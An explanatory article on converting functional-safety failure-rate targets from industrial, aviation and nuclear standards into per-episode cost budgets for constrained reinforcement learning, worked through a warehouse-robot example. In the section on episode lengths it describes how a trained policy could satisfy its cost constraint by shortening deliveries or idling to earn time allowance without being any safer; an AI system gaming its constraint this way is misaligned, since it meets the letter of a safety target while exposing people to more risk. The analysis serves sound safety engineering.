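# Translating functional-safety failure-rate targets into cost budgets for episodic reinforcement learning

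## What is a failure-rate target, and what is a cost budget?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment meant to prevent harm, such as the circuit that cuts the gas when a furnace flame goes out, or the scanner that stops a driverless truck before it reaches a person. Because all equipment fails sometimes, designers of protective equipment work to a failure-rate target, a number that limits how often it may fail dangerously.

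Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the program also receives a numerical cost when it does something unwanted. The designer sets a limit, called the cost budget, on the average total cost per run of the task.

Anyone who wants to put a learned controller into a machine with a failure-rate target has to translate that target into a cost budget. The two quantities come from different fields, functional safety and reinforcement learning, and measure different things.

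### Failures per hour, per demand and per year

Industrial engineers take many of their definitions from IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its targets apply to safety functions, each of which is one protective task, such as stopping a truck when someone stands in its path. Some of these functions operate all the time. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* reproduces the IEC's account of this continuous mode: the function keeps the equipment in its safe state, and a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless another safeguard prevents it. Burner control in furnaces is one of the examples. The control can fail during any hour that the burner runs, so it makes sense to state the target as a rate per hour.

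Failure-rate targets are based on the hazard rate, written λ, which is the expected number of dangerous failures per unit of operating time, given no failure so far. If a system is still working, the probability that it fails dangerously within the next short interval Δt is about λΔt. IEC 61508 uses a related measure, PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. (The acronym comes from "probability of dangerous failure per hour", a phrase the standard no longer uses.) PFH is averaged over a stated period and drops the condition "no failure so far", and the standard includes a note against confusing the two. The confusion is often harmless. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on applying these definitions to software, shows that PFH equals λ when failures form a Poisson process, meaning that the rate is constant and does not depend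 on the past.

Other safety functions act only when something calls on them. A smoke detector, the example that the testing company Intertek (2026) uses, may go years before it has to respond to a fire. Each occasion that calls on a safety function to act is a demand. The IEC 61508 measure for these functions is PFDavg, the average probability that a safety function fails when a demand occurs, as when the alarm stays silent during a fire. PFDavg applies to low-demand mode, in which demands occur at most once a year and at most twice as often as proof tests, according to Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary.

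A sensor can fail without anyone noticing, so the probability that the detector is dead rises steadily after each test and drops at the next, in a sawtooth pattern. PFDavg is the average of this probability over time, which is also the fraction of time in which the detector could not have responded. Testing more often lowers it. The division between the modes may change. The draft third edition of the definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), lists low, high and continuous demand as three separate modes, and adds a group of terms for artificial intelligence.

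Risk can also be expressed as a frequency per year. A "hundred-year flood", for example, has a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring in any given year. Nuclear engineers use core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. The US regulator's glossary entry, NRC's *Core damage frequency*, ties the figure to the reactor's design and operation. Core damage frequency counts accidents to a whole plant, whereas PFH applies to a single safety function. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise gives tolerable hazard rates for railways "per hour and per function", so a train with twenty safety functions has twenty targets.

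The same railway paper equates the strictest level with one failure in 100,000 years. According to the chapter on software modelling, it is odd to call such a number a frequency, since the systems come nowhere near that many hours of operation. The number is a model's prediction that nobody will ever check by counting failures.

The chapter's argument implies that a learned controller can have a hazard rate, even though it is software and does not wear out. A program that fails on a given input fails on it every time, but if the inputs arrive at random, so do the failures. PFDavg applies less well to learned controllers. Strictly, it measures how much of the time a function is unavailable, and a program that is always running but sometimes wrong has an unavailability of zero. The relevant number for a learned controller is the chance that it responds wrongly to a demand, which the chapter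 treats as a separate quantity.

### Policies, episodes and costs

In reinforcement learning, time usually advances in steps. At each step the controller observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, and the surroundings then move to a new state. The controller picks actions using a rule called the policy, written π. For each state, the policy gives either one action or a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run of the task, from a start state to termination or a time limit. The start state usually varies at random, and the effects of actions may too, so two episodes under the same policy can differ considerably.

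The designer writes the cost function, which assigns a non-negative number to each step. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) studies locomotion tasks in which a step has a cost of 1 if the simulated robot exceeds a speed limit and 0 otherwise. The cost of an episode is the sum of the costs of its steps. Many formulations also apply a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the cost incurred t steps after the start by γ to the power t. Later costs then count for less, unless γ is 1.

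The standard problem is then to find the policy with the highest expected return (the sum of rewards) among those whose expected cost stays within the budget d:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t} c_t\right]\le d$$

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, T is the number of steps in the episode, and the expectation is over the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

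Papers on safe reinforcement learning trace the CMDP to Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), though Altman had already worked out a discounted version in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*. The 1999 book deals with a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and that minimises one cost while keeping the others under fixed limits. Limiting an average is natural for delay but less obviously right for collisions. Safe reinforcement learning nevertheless adopted the formulation unchanged, and *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the field, calls the bound on expected cumulative cost the most widely adopted approach.

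### What the average hides

The constraint limits the average cost over episodes but not the cost of any single episode. Tetteh and Fleming give an example with a budget of 25, in which a policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, even though one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming measured a similar pattern in policies trained with CPO, a standard constrained algorithm. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, the mean cost was 19, while the worst tenth of the episodes averaged 139.

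*SteinGate* (2026) objects that under an expected-cost limit, a policy can offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls the safety in CMDPs statistical. It distinguishes this from hard safety, where the constraint holds at every time step, and reports that process plants typically need hard safety.

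But a failure-rate target is also an average. A system that meets a target of one dangerous failure per ten million hours could still fail tomorrow, so a safety engineer has no reason to reject the CMDP just because it uses averages. The two traditions differ in what they average. An hourly failure rate counts each dangerous failure as one event, while costs vary in size, so one very bad episode can weigh as much as a hundred slightly bad ones.

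| | Rate per hour (PFH) | Probability per demand (PFDavg) | Frequency per year (core damage) | Cost budget (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Failures per hour | None; it is a probability | Accidents per reactor-year | Cost per episode, on a scale the designer picks |
| Event counted | Dangerous failure of one safety function | No response from the function when needed | Damage to the reactor's fuel | Anything to which the cost function gives a positive number |
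| Averaged over | Hours of operation | Possible moments of demand between tests | Years of operation of that reactor | Episodes under one policy, from random start states |
| Time covered | A stated period of operation | None, until someone supplies the demand rate | One year | One episode, however long |

The bottom row shows the clearest mismatch. A cost budget does not specify a duration, so the same d can apply to a task that lasts ten seconds or one that lasts a working day. It permits more failures per hour for the shorter task.

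The difference in the events row is harder to fix because it depends on the cost function. If a robot leans against a person for forty steps, a cost function that counts steps of contact gives a total of forty, but a safety engineer would record one failure. Some designs bring the two closer. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) end the episode at the first violation and give it a cost of one, so the expected cost can be interpreted as a discounted probability of failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a cost function for which meeting the budget also limits the probability of failure, although the two constraints are not equivalent.

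Safe-reinforcement-learning papers differ on the population over which the constraint must hold. Tomilin and colleagues formally require it to hold from every start state, but in their experiments they call a policy safe when its cost averages below 25 over 128 episodes. It also matters which policy must meet the constraint. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms meet it only once training has converged and may break it along the way. That is harmless in a simulator, but a machine that keeps learning on a factory floor has to meet its target in the first hour too.

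ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on control systems, also calculates PFH from Markov models, so these differences don't come from incompatible mathematics. The states in its models describe which parts of the control hardware still work, while those in a CMDP describe the controller's situation and usually assume that the hardware works.

A case from Siemens shows the gap in a real machine. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a protective system around a humanoid robot that picks up and puts down small cubes beside a conveyor. A light curtain detects anyone who enters, and a safety controller orders a stop. Engineers can assign a PFH to both parts. In the Siemens reference design that the team cites, detection has a PFH of 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and the controller 5.00 × 10⁻⁹. In an ordinary machine,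 the last part would be a pair of switches that cut the power, which also have a PFH. But a walking humanoid falls over without power, so it has to use a control policy to keep its balance as it stops, and nobody has established a PFH for that part of the system.

### A robot with a target

The running example from here on is a wheeled robot that carries goods around a warehouse where people also work. Its policy issues 20 commands a second, which Nav2's *Controller Server* documentation lists as the default rate for that widely used open-source navigation package. An episode is one delivery and lasts ten minutes, or 12,000 steps. A dangerous failure is a failure to stop for a person in the robot's path. The target is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

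That target is realistic for this kind of machine. It lies between the PFH values that the warehouse-robot maker MiR lists in its *Safety functions overview* for personnel detection (7.36 × 10⁻⁷) and the emergency stop (5.54 × 10⁻⁸). Both functions have performance level d, one of five reliability grades for machine controls. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) reports that the standard for driverless trucks requires this level for detecting people and controlling the brakes.

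At 10⁻⁷ per hour, a robot running day and night would fail dangerously about once in 1,140 years. A thousand such robots would have a little under one dangerous failure a year in total. This is perhaps the better way to picture the rate, since warehouse operators buy robots in fleets.

The discount factor causes a problem here because it gives late collisions almost no weight. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a collision one minute into the delivery is 1,200 steps from the start, and its weight in the discounted sum is about six millionths of that of a collision at the first step. Collisions in the last nine tenths of the delivery would therefore barely count toward a budget on that sum. Researchers often avoid this problem in testing. Tetteh and Fleming, like Tomilin and colleagues, train with discounting but evaluate finished policies on undiscounted episode costs.

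The engineer who trains this robot has to choose a value for d. Tetteh and Fleming used 25 for episodes of at most 1,000 steps, in a simulator where each violation at each step adds one unit of cost. The engineer needs a value that corresponds to at most one dangerous failure per ten million hours.

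## What do the industrial, aviation and nuclear targets measure?

The warehouse robot's target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour comes from the machinery industry. Engineers of chemical plants, airliners and reactors work to similar-looking targets, but these can't be compared by size alone because each limits the rate of a different kind of event. A cost function built to match one of these targets has to count the same kind of event.

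### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level combines a tenfold range of failure probability or failure rate with requirements on how engineers develop the function. NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a textbook by the reliability engineer Marvin Rausand, gives the ranges for both modes of operation:

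| Level | Low demand: PFDavg | High demand or continuous: PFH (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each range excludes its upper limit, so a function with a PFH of exactly 10⁻⁷ is SIL 2 and one with a slightly lower PFH is SIL 3. The lower limit in the SIL 4 row is also the lowest figure that anyone may claim for a single safety system. IEC says these limits represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

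The columns divide at one demand a year, or about 1.15 × 10⁻⁴ demands per hour. A function with more frequent demands is in high-demand mode. The warehouse robot meets people many times in a shift, so the right-hand column applies to it, and its target is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

The table dates from the second edition of the standard, published in 2010. The third edition is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The IEC draft keeps one table for low-demand mode and another for high-demand and continuous modes, and its list of technical changes includes no new ranges.

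For the low-demand column, engineers need a way to get from a failure rate to a PFDavg. Take a single channel, such as one sensor, that fails dangerously at a constant rate λ. Suppose that its failures stay hidden until somebody runs a proof test, and that a test every T hours returns it to perfect condition. (T here is a number of hours between tests, not the length of an episode.) At t hours after a test, the probability that the sensor is dead is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as it is small. Averaging over the interval gives

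$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt\approx\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The factor of one half appears because a hidden failure lasts, on average, half an interval before a test reveals it.

Suppose the sensor has a λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 57 years. If it is tested every year (8,760 hours), its PFDavg is 8.8 × 10⁻³, in the SIL 2 range. If it is tested every month, its PFDavg is 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, in the SIL 3 range. In high-demand mode, the same sensor has a PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and only reaches SIL 1, however often it is tested, because demands come so often that one will probably arrive before a test finds the fault. Based on these numbers alone, the same sensor can fall into three different SILs, depending on its demand mode and test interval.

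The simple formula assumes that each test finds every failure. PR electronics' *Process Industry Guide to SIL & Functional Safety* gives a longer version that allows for missed failures. If the yearly test finds 90 percent of the sensor's failures and the rest stay hidden for a service life of ten years, PFDavg rises to 1.7 × 10⁻², which puts the sensor back in SIL 1.

Even with perfect tests, the probability that the sensor has failed rises to nearly twice its average just before each yearly test, and it exceeds the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻² about 43 percent of the time. IEC suggests that organisations with long test intervals may want a second criterion, such as keeping the probability below the limit 90 percent of the time, which this sensor would not meet.

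### Why the two tables differ by 10,000 hours

On every row of the table, the PFDavg limit divided by the PFH limit is 10,000 hours. The reason lies in how often a low-demand function lets something dangerous happen. A hazardous event occurs when a demand arrives and the function fails to respond, so

$$\text{hazardous events per hour}=\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}\times\text{demands per hour}$$

If a function has a PFDavg of 10⁻³, the upper limit of SIL 3, and faces exactly one demand a year, it allows 10⁻³ ÷ 8,760, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, hazardous events per hour. The upper limit for SIL 3 in the other column is 10⁻⁷, which would match exactly if a year had 10,000 hours.

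A given SIL therefore corresponds to roughly the same rate of hazardous events on both sides of the dividing line, but only near it. If the demand comes once in ten years, the same SIL 3 function allows a tenth as many hazardous events as at one demand per year. PFDavg measures how good the protection is, while the rate of harm also depends on how often demands occur.

The multiplication works only if a demand is over in an instant. NTNU gives the example of a fire pump that fails to start in 2 percent of fires. A fire takes three hours to put out, and a running pump breaks down at a rate of 0.01 per hour, which adds another 3 percent chance of failure. With one fire every 20 years, a fire gets out of control about once in 400 years. Counting only the failures to start would give once in 1,000 years. A learned controller that steers a machine through an emergency resembles the running pump,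 since it can fail at any point during the emergency.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aircraft certification limits the probability of failure conditions, which are states of the airplane caused by failures or errors. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Its probability should be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. Less severe conditions have looser limits.

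The number goes back to Concorde. An appendix to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells how the British aviation authority arrived at it. In the 1960s, the authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the airplane's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. It then assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

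$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

The last step was for convenience. The original Concorde standard had no figure for an individual catastrophic condition, only the 10⁻⁷ for all of them combined. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. With a fixed share for each condition, an engineer could assess each one separately. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. According to the FAA, the values have not changed since Concorde because airplanes certified with them, together with the accompanying design rules, have been acceptably safe in service.

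So 10⁻⁹ is based on an order-of-magnitude accident rate, a rough percentage and an assumed count. The FAA's practice reflects this imprecision, since a calculated probability of up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the airplane as a whole. If all airplanes of one type fly 100 million hours over their lifetimes, a condition at the limit has an expected 0.1 occurrences, so it would probably never happen. A hundred such conditions would have a combined expected total of ten occurrences. An airplane with 300 conditions could have a total rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour without any of them exceeding the limit. These rates cover only the tenth of severe accidents that the British authority attributed to systems. The FAA states that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

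The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a condition is likely to occur over the life of all airplanes of the type, divided by their total operating hours. In practice, engineers calculate the probability for a typical flight and divide it by the length of that flight. This can understate the risk of a failure that is dangerous only briefly. If a fault is dangerous only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, dividing by a ten-hour flight gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, although the landing is no safer than after a short flight. Under the circular, engineers therefore divide by one hour for conditions tied to one phase of flight, whatever the length of the flight. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when the danger is concentrated in a small part of an episode.

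### Core damage and large early release

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses two main objectives for reactors, a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and a large early release frequency below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. A large early release is a significant, unmitigated escape of radioactive material from the containment building before people nearby have had time to evacuate, so that some could suffer immediate harm.

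Both objectives descend from the NRC's safety goals of 1986, which contain neither number. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the history. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, an advisory committee proposed a set of trial goals that included 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for a large-scale melting of fuel. A trial policy of 1983 contained the same figure for core melt. The final policy dropped it and kept two objectives about deaths:

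- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

Later industry guidance, which the NRC endorsed with some clarifications, gives the two targets as 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The first figure implies that other accidents kill about one person in 2,000 each year.

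These objectives concern what the public cares about, but they are hard to apply to a particular plant. An analyst has to trace an accident from the first fault through core damage and the containment to the people living nearby, and the uncertainty grows along the way. The frequency of core damage is easier to estimate because it comes earlier in the chain. In 1990 the Commission accepted a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules about accident prevention.

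The release objective took longer. The 1986 policy had proposed, for further study, that a large release should occur less than once in a million reactor-years, and the staff tried for years to define "large". By 1993 they had concluded that, at this frequency, any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop. In 1997 they instead proposed 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for a large *early* release. They had used existing risk assessments to work out what frequency would ensure the prompt-death objective was met without undue conservatism. This frequency meets the objective of 5 × 10⁻⁷ if a person near the plant has at most a one-in-twenty chance of dying when such a release occurs, since 10⁻⁵ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

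The core damage frequency objective is stricter than the health objectives it stands in for. In *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, Callan (1997), who headed the NRC's staff, told the commissioners that some plants with acceptable health risks would not meet the core-damage objective of 10⁻⁴. He also warned against using it without a release objective, because that could suggest that a plant hardly needs a good containment. When both objectives apply, at most one in ten core-damage accidents can become a large early release at a plant right at the core-damage limit.

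Callan also objected that a yearly average spreads short periods of higher risk over the whole year. A reactor's risk can be substantially higher during some maintenance operations.

### Which numbers are law?

None of these failure rates is itself a legal limit. For large airplanes, the binding text is section 25.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations, which requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any that results from a single failure. The 10⁻⁹ figure appears only in the circular, which describes one acceptable way to show compliance; manufacturers may propose others. The FAA states in the circular's opening paragraph that it does not have the force of law. A calculated value below 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

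The nuclear objectives are guidance too. When the Commission accepted the core-damage benchmark in 1990, it said that such objectives were not to become requirements themselves. They matter mostly when an owner wants to change a plant. Under the NRC guideline of 1997, the owner of a plant with a core damage frequency above 10⁻⁴ should propose only changes that lower that frequency or leave it roughly the same.

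US law does set numerical limits for reactors, but they are of a different kind. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports that the new reactor rule, Part 53, limits the dose at the site boundary to 25 rem for the accidents that a plant's design must withstand. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains that applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives for other events. The NRC's draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), describes approaches that the regulator would accept.

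IEC standards are recommendations. IEC 61508 defines the four levels but does not assign a level to any function. The user has to work that out from the tolerable risk, which according to IEC depends on national law and the user organisation's own criteria. The tolerable risk is usually lower where the public is exposed than where only employees are. But a company that claims SIL 3 for a function has to meet the SIL 3 range to conform to the standard.

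### The targets on one scale

A year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁴ per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This conversion, together with an assumed demand rate for the low-demand functions, puts all the targets on one scale. The table uses the upper limit of each SIL's range.

| Target | As stated | Per hour | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 3, low demand, one demand a year | 10⁻³ per demand | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | One safety function |
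| SIL 3, high demand or continuous | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | One safety function |
| Warehouse robot | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Failure of one robot to stop for a person |
| All catastrophic failure conditions (Concorde) | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | All the systems of one airplane |
| SIL 3, low demand, one demand in ten years | 10⁻³ per demand | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | One safety function |
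| Core damage | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | One whole reactor |
| SIL 4, high demand or continuous | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | One safety function |
| Large early release | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | One whole reactor |
| One catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | One of perhaps a hundred in an airplane |
| Prompt death near a reactor | 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year | 5.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | One average person within a mile |

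Several of these rates are almost equal even though the risks differ. Core damage and SIL 4 both come to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the core-damage figure covers all causes, from broken pumps to earthquakes, while the SIL 4 figure covers one safety function out of perhaps many. Neither event necessarily hurts anyone. A damaged core may stay inside its containment, and a dangerous failure of a safety function causes injury only if someone is there and cannot get out of the way.

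The targets for a large early release and a catastrophic failure condition are also close, at about 10⁻⁹ per hour. A large early release threatens everyone who lives near the plant and may contaminate land, a harm for which the NRC has no goal. A catastrophic failure condition threatens the people on one airplane, but an airplane has many such conditions, and their combined allowance is a hundred times larger.

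A person's risk also depends on how long they are exposed. Someone who flies 50 hours a year on airplanes that just meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour has a yearly chance of 5 × 10⁻⁶ of being aboard during a catastrophic system failure. That is ten times the yearly limit on the risk of prompt death for someone living near a reactor, who is exposed around the clock.

The warehouse robot's limit covers only failures to stop for a person. If the engineer's cost function also penalizes scraped shelves and late deliveries, its total will include events that the limit does not cover.

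## How does a rate per hour become a budget per episode?

The warehouse robot may have at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and each delivery lasts ten minutes. To turn that rate into a cost budget, the engineer can follow Berducci and Grosu by giving the first failure to stop for a person a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. That first failure also ends the episode, so the total cost of a delivery is either 0 or 1, and its average over many deliveries is the probability that a delivery contains a dangerous failure.

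### The basic conversion

Let T be the length of an episode in hours, and suppose that the hazard rate λ is constant. Divide the episode into n short steps, each lasting T/n hours. A robot that has not failed yet gets through the next step with probability 1 − λT/n, so it gets through all of them with probability (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the steps become shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). The budget is the probability of the opposite outcome, at least one failure:

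$$d = 1-e^{-\lambda T}\approx \lambda T$$

For the robot, T is one sixth of an hour, so

$$d \approx 10^{-7}\times\tfrac{1}{6}\approx 1.7\times 10^{-8}$$

This is one failure in 60 million deliveries. At ten minutes each, 60 million deliveries take ten million hours, which matches the original target.

The approximation λT is always slightly too high, but here the error is less than one part in a hundred million. The error reaches 5 percent when λT is about 0.1, which at the robot's target rate would require an episode of a million hours, or 114 years.

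The assumption of a constant rate matters more. For hardware, the FAA tells engineers to use the rate a component settles into after early failures and before it wears out. But a learned policy's hazard rate rises when more people are around, for example at a change of shift. If the rate varies during the episode, λT becomes the integral of λ(t) over the episode.

### The allowance for a single step

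The robot's policy issues 20 commands a second, or 12,000 in a delivery. Spread evenly, the budget allows each step a failure probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². This figure depends on how often the policy acts:

| Commands per second | Steps per delivery | Allowance per step | Budget per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 | 12,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 30,000 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
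| 100 | 60,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

If the engineer speeds up the controller from 20 to 100 commands a second and keeps the old allowance per step, the robot is allowed to fail five times as often per hour. The episode budget stays the same, because it depends only on elapsed time.

The allowance per step is only an accounting figure, and the risks at different steps are not independent. Two commands a hundredth of a second apart respond to nearly the same scene, so a policy that overlooks a person will probably overlook them for many steps in a row. Adding the allowances is still correct, because the probability of failing during the delivery is the sum of the probabilities that the first failure happens at each step. A delivery can have only one first failure, so these probabilities add up whether or not the steps are independent.

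Some methods apply a limit to each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a mechanism that compares the cost of each proposed action with a threshold and changes the action if necessary. The threshold depends on the remaining budget, the number of steps left, and the circumstances. To use such a mechanism, the engineer would need an estimate of each action's risk, because the robot's actual cost stays at 0 until the failure happens.

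If the threshold is the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps, a robot that uses none of its budget during the first five minutes in an empty aisle can use all of it in the last five. Its allowed rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the target, although the average over the delivery is still 10⁻⁷. This satisfies a limit on PFH, which is an average, but not a limit on the hazard rate at every moment.

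### Episodes of different lengths

So far every delivery has taken exactly ten minutes, but in most reinforcement learning tasks episode length varies and depends on the policy. In Tetteh and Fleming's formulation, for example, an episode may end at any time up to a fixed limit, but the budget d is the same however early it ends.

A policy can meet this budget and still exceed the hourly target if it shortens the episodes. Suppose that training produces a policy that delivers in five minutes and has the same failure probability per delivery, 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. A robot that is always busy now makes twelve deliveries an hour instead of six, so it fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the target. If the reward favours quick deliveries, as it probably does, training will push the policy towards faster deliveries.

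The faster robot causes more failures per day only if the warehouse uses the time saved to make more deliveries. If the number of deliveries stays the same, the robot spends the extra time parked and the expected number of failures per day doesn't change, whereas doubling the deliveries doubles it. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that aviation accident statistics also come in different units, per flight, per departure or per flight hour, and it prefers hours because time of exposure to risk "relates best to our lives". The robot's target is also per hour, so a cost constraint has to take the length of the delivery into account.

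The correct constraint follows from counting. Let C be the cost of an episode, still 0 or 1. Over a large number N of episodes, the robot has about N × E[C] failures in about N × E[T] hours. The number of episodes cancels out:

$$\text{failures per hour}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

The FAA's average probability per flight hour has the same form.

The hourly failure rate is the average failure probability per delivery divided by the average delivery length. Suppose half of the deliveries take 2 minutes and half take 18, and each has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. The average length is 10 minutes, so the robot has 6 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and meets its target. An engineer who instead calculates an hourly rate for each kind of delivery and averages the two gets 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ and wrongly rejects the policy.

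Analysing only a delivery of average length is also risky. In its circular, the FAA gives the example of a fluid leak that becomes critical only on flights longer than average. An analysis of the average flight would miss it, so the FAA calls for a better model in such cases. Similarly, if a robot's battery runs low after 15 minutes and the average delivery is shorter than that, an analysis of the average delivery would miss the low battery.

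A CMDP limits an expected sum, and the target is now a ratio of two expectations. But the condition that E[C]/E[T] is at most λ is the same as the condition that E[C] − λE[T] is at most zero, and the length of an episode is the sum of its time steps. So the engineer can subtract a small time allowance from the cost of every step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\left(c_t-\lambda\,\Delta t\right)\right]\le 0$$

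Here c_t is the original cost at step t and Δt is the duration of a step in hours. The sum is undiscounted because every hour of operation counts equally toward the target. A safe step now has a cost of −1.4 × 10⁻¹², and a step with a failure has a cost of just under 1. For the five-minute policy, the expected number of failures is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and the time allowance is 0.8 × 10⁻⁸, so the expected sum is positive and the policy violates the constraint.

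The ratio form is also exact when the hazard rate is constant and the episode stops at the first failure. In that case, E[C] is 1 − e^(−λT), where T is the planned length. The expected episode length is (1 − e^(−λT))/λ, a little less than T because some episodes stop early. Dividing E[C] by the expected length gives λ.

The new costs are negative on safe steps, but the usual definition of a CMDP in safe reinforcement learning, including Tetteh and Fleming's, requires costs of zero or more. If an algorithm relies on that requirement, the engineer can instead keep the original costs, measure the average episode length during training, and reset the budget to λ times that length whenever the policy changes.

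The other difficulty is that a policy can earn allowance by wasting time. A policy with a failure probability of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per ten-minute delivery is over the limit by a factor of two, but it could meet the constraint by parking in an empty corner for another ten minutes, which makes no one safer. A reward for quick deliveries discourages this but doesn't rule it out. The engineer could instead grant the allowance only for steps in which the robot is moving, or in which someone could be in its path, but would then have to decide which hours should count.

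### Hazards confined to one phase

Suppose the robot meets people only in one busy passage, where it spends one minute of each ten-minute delivery. Its hazard rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour there and zero elsewhere. The failure probability over the whole delivery is 10⁻⁶ × 1/60, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which equals the budget. But while the robot is in the passage, the people there face ten times the target rate.

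Aircraft engineers have the same problem with failures that matter only during one phase of flight, such as landing. American and European regulators define the average probability per flight hour in nearly the same words but handle these failures differently. The FAA divides by one hour, as described earlier.

The European method, set out in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules and guidance, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, also accounts for at-risk time, the period in which an item's failure can cause the effect in question, but only when calculating the probability per flight. If a fault can cause harm only when it arises during landing, the engineer counts only the landing minutes. The last step is always to divide the probability per flight by the average flight duration, with no exception for hazards in a single phase.

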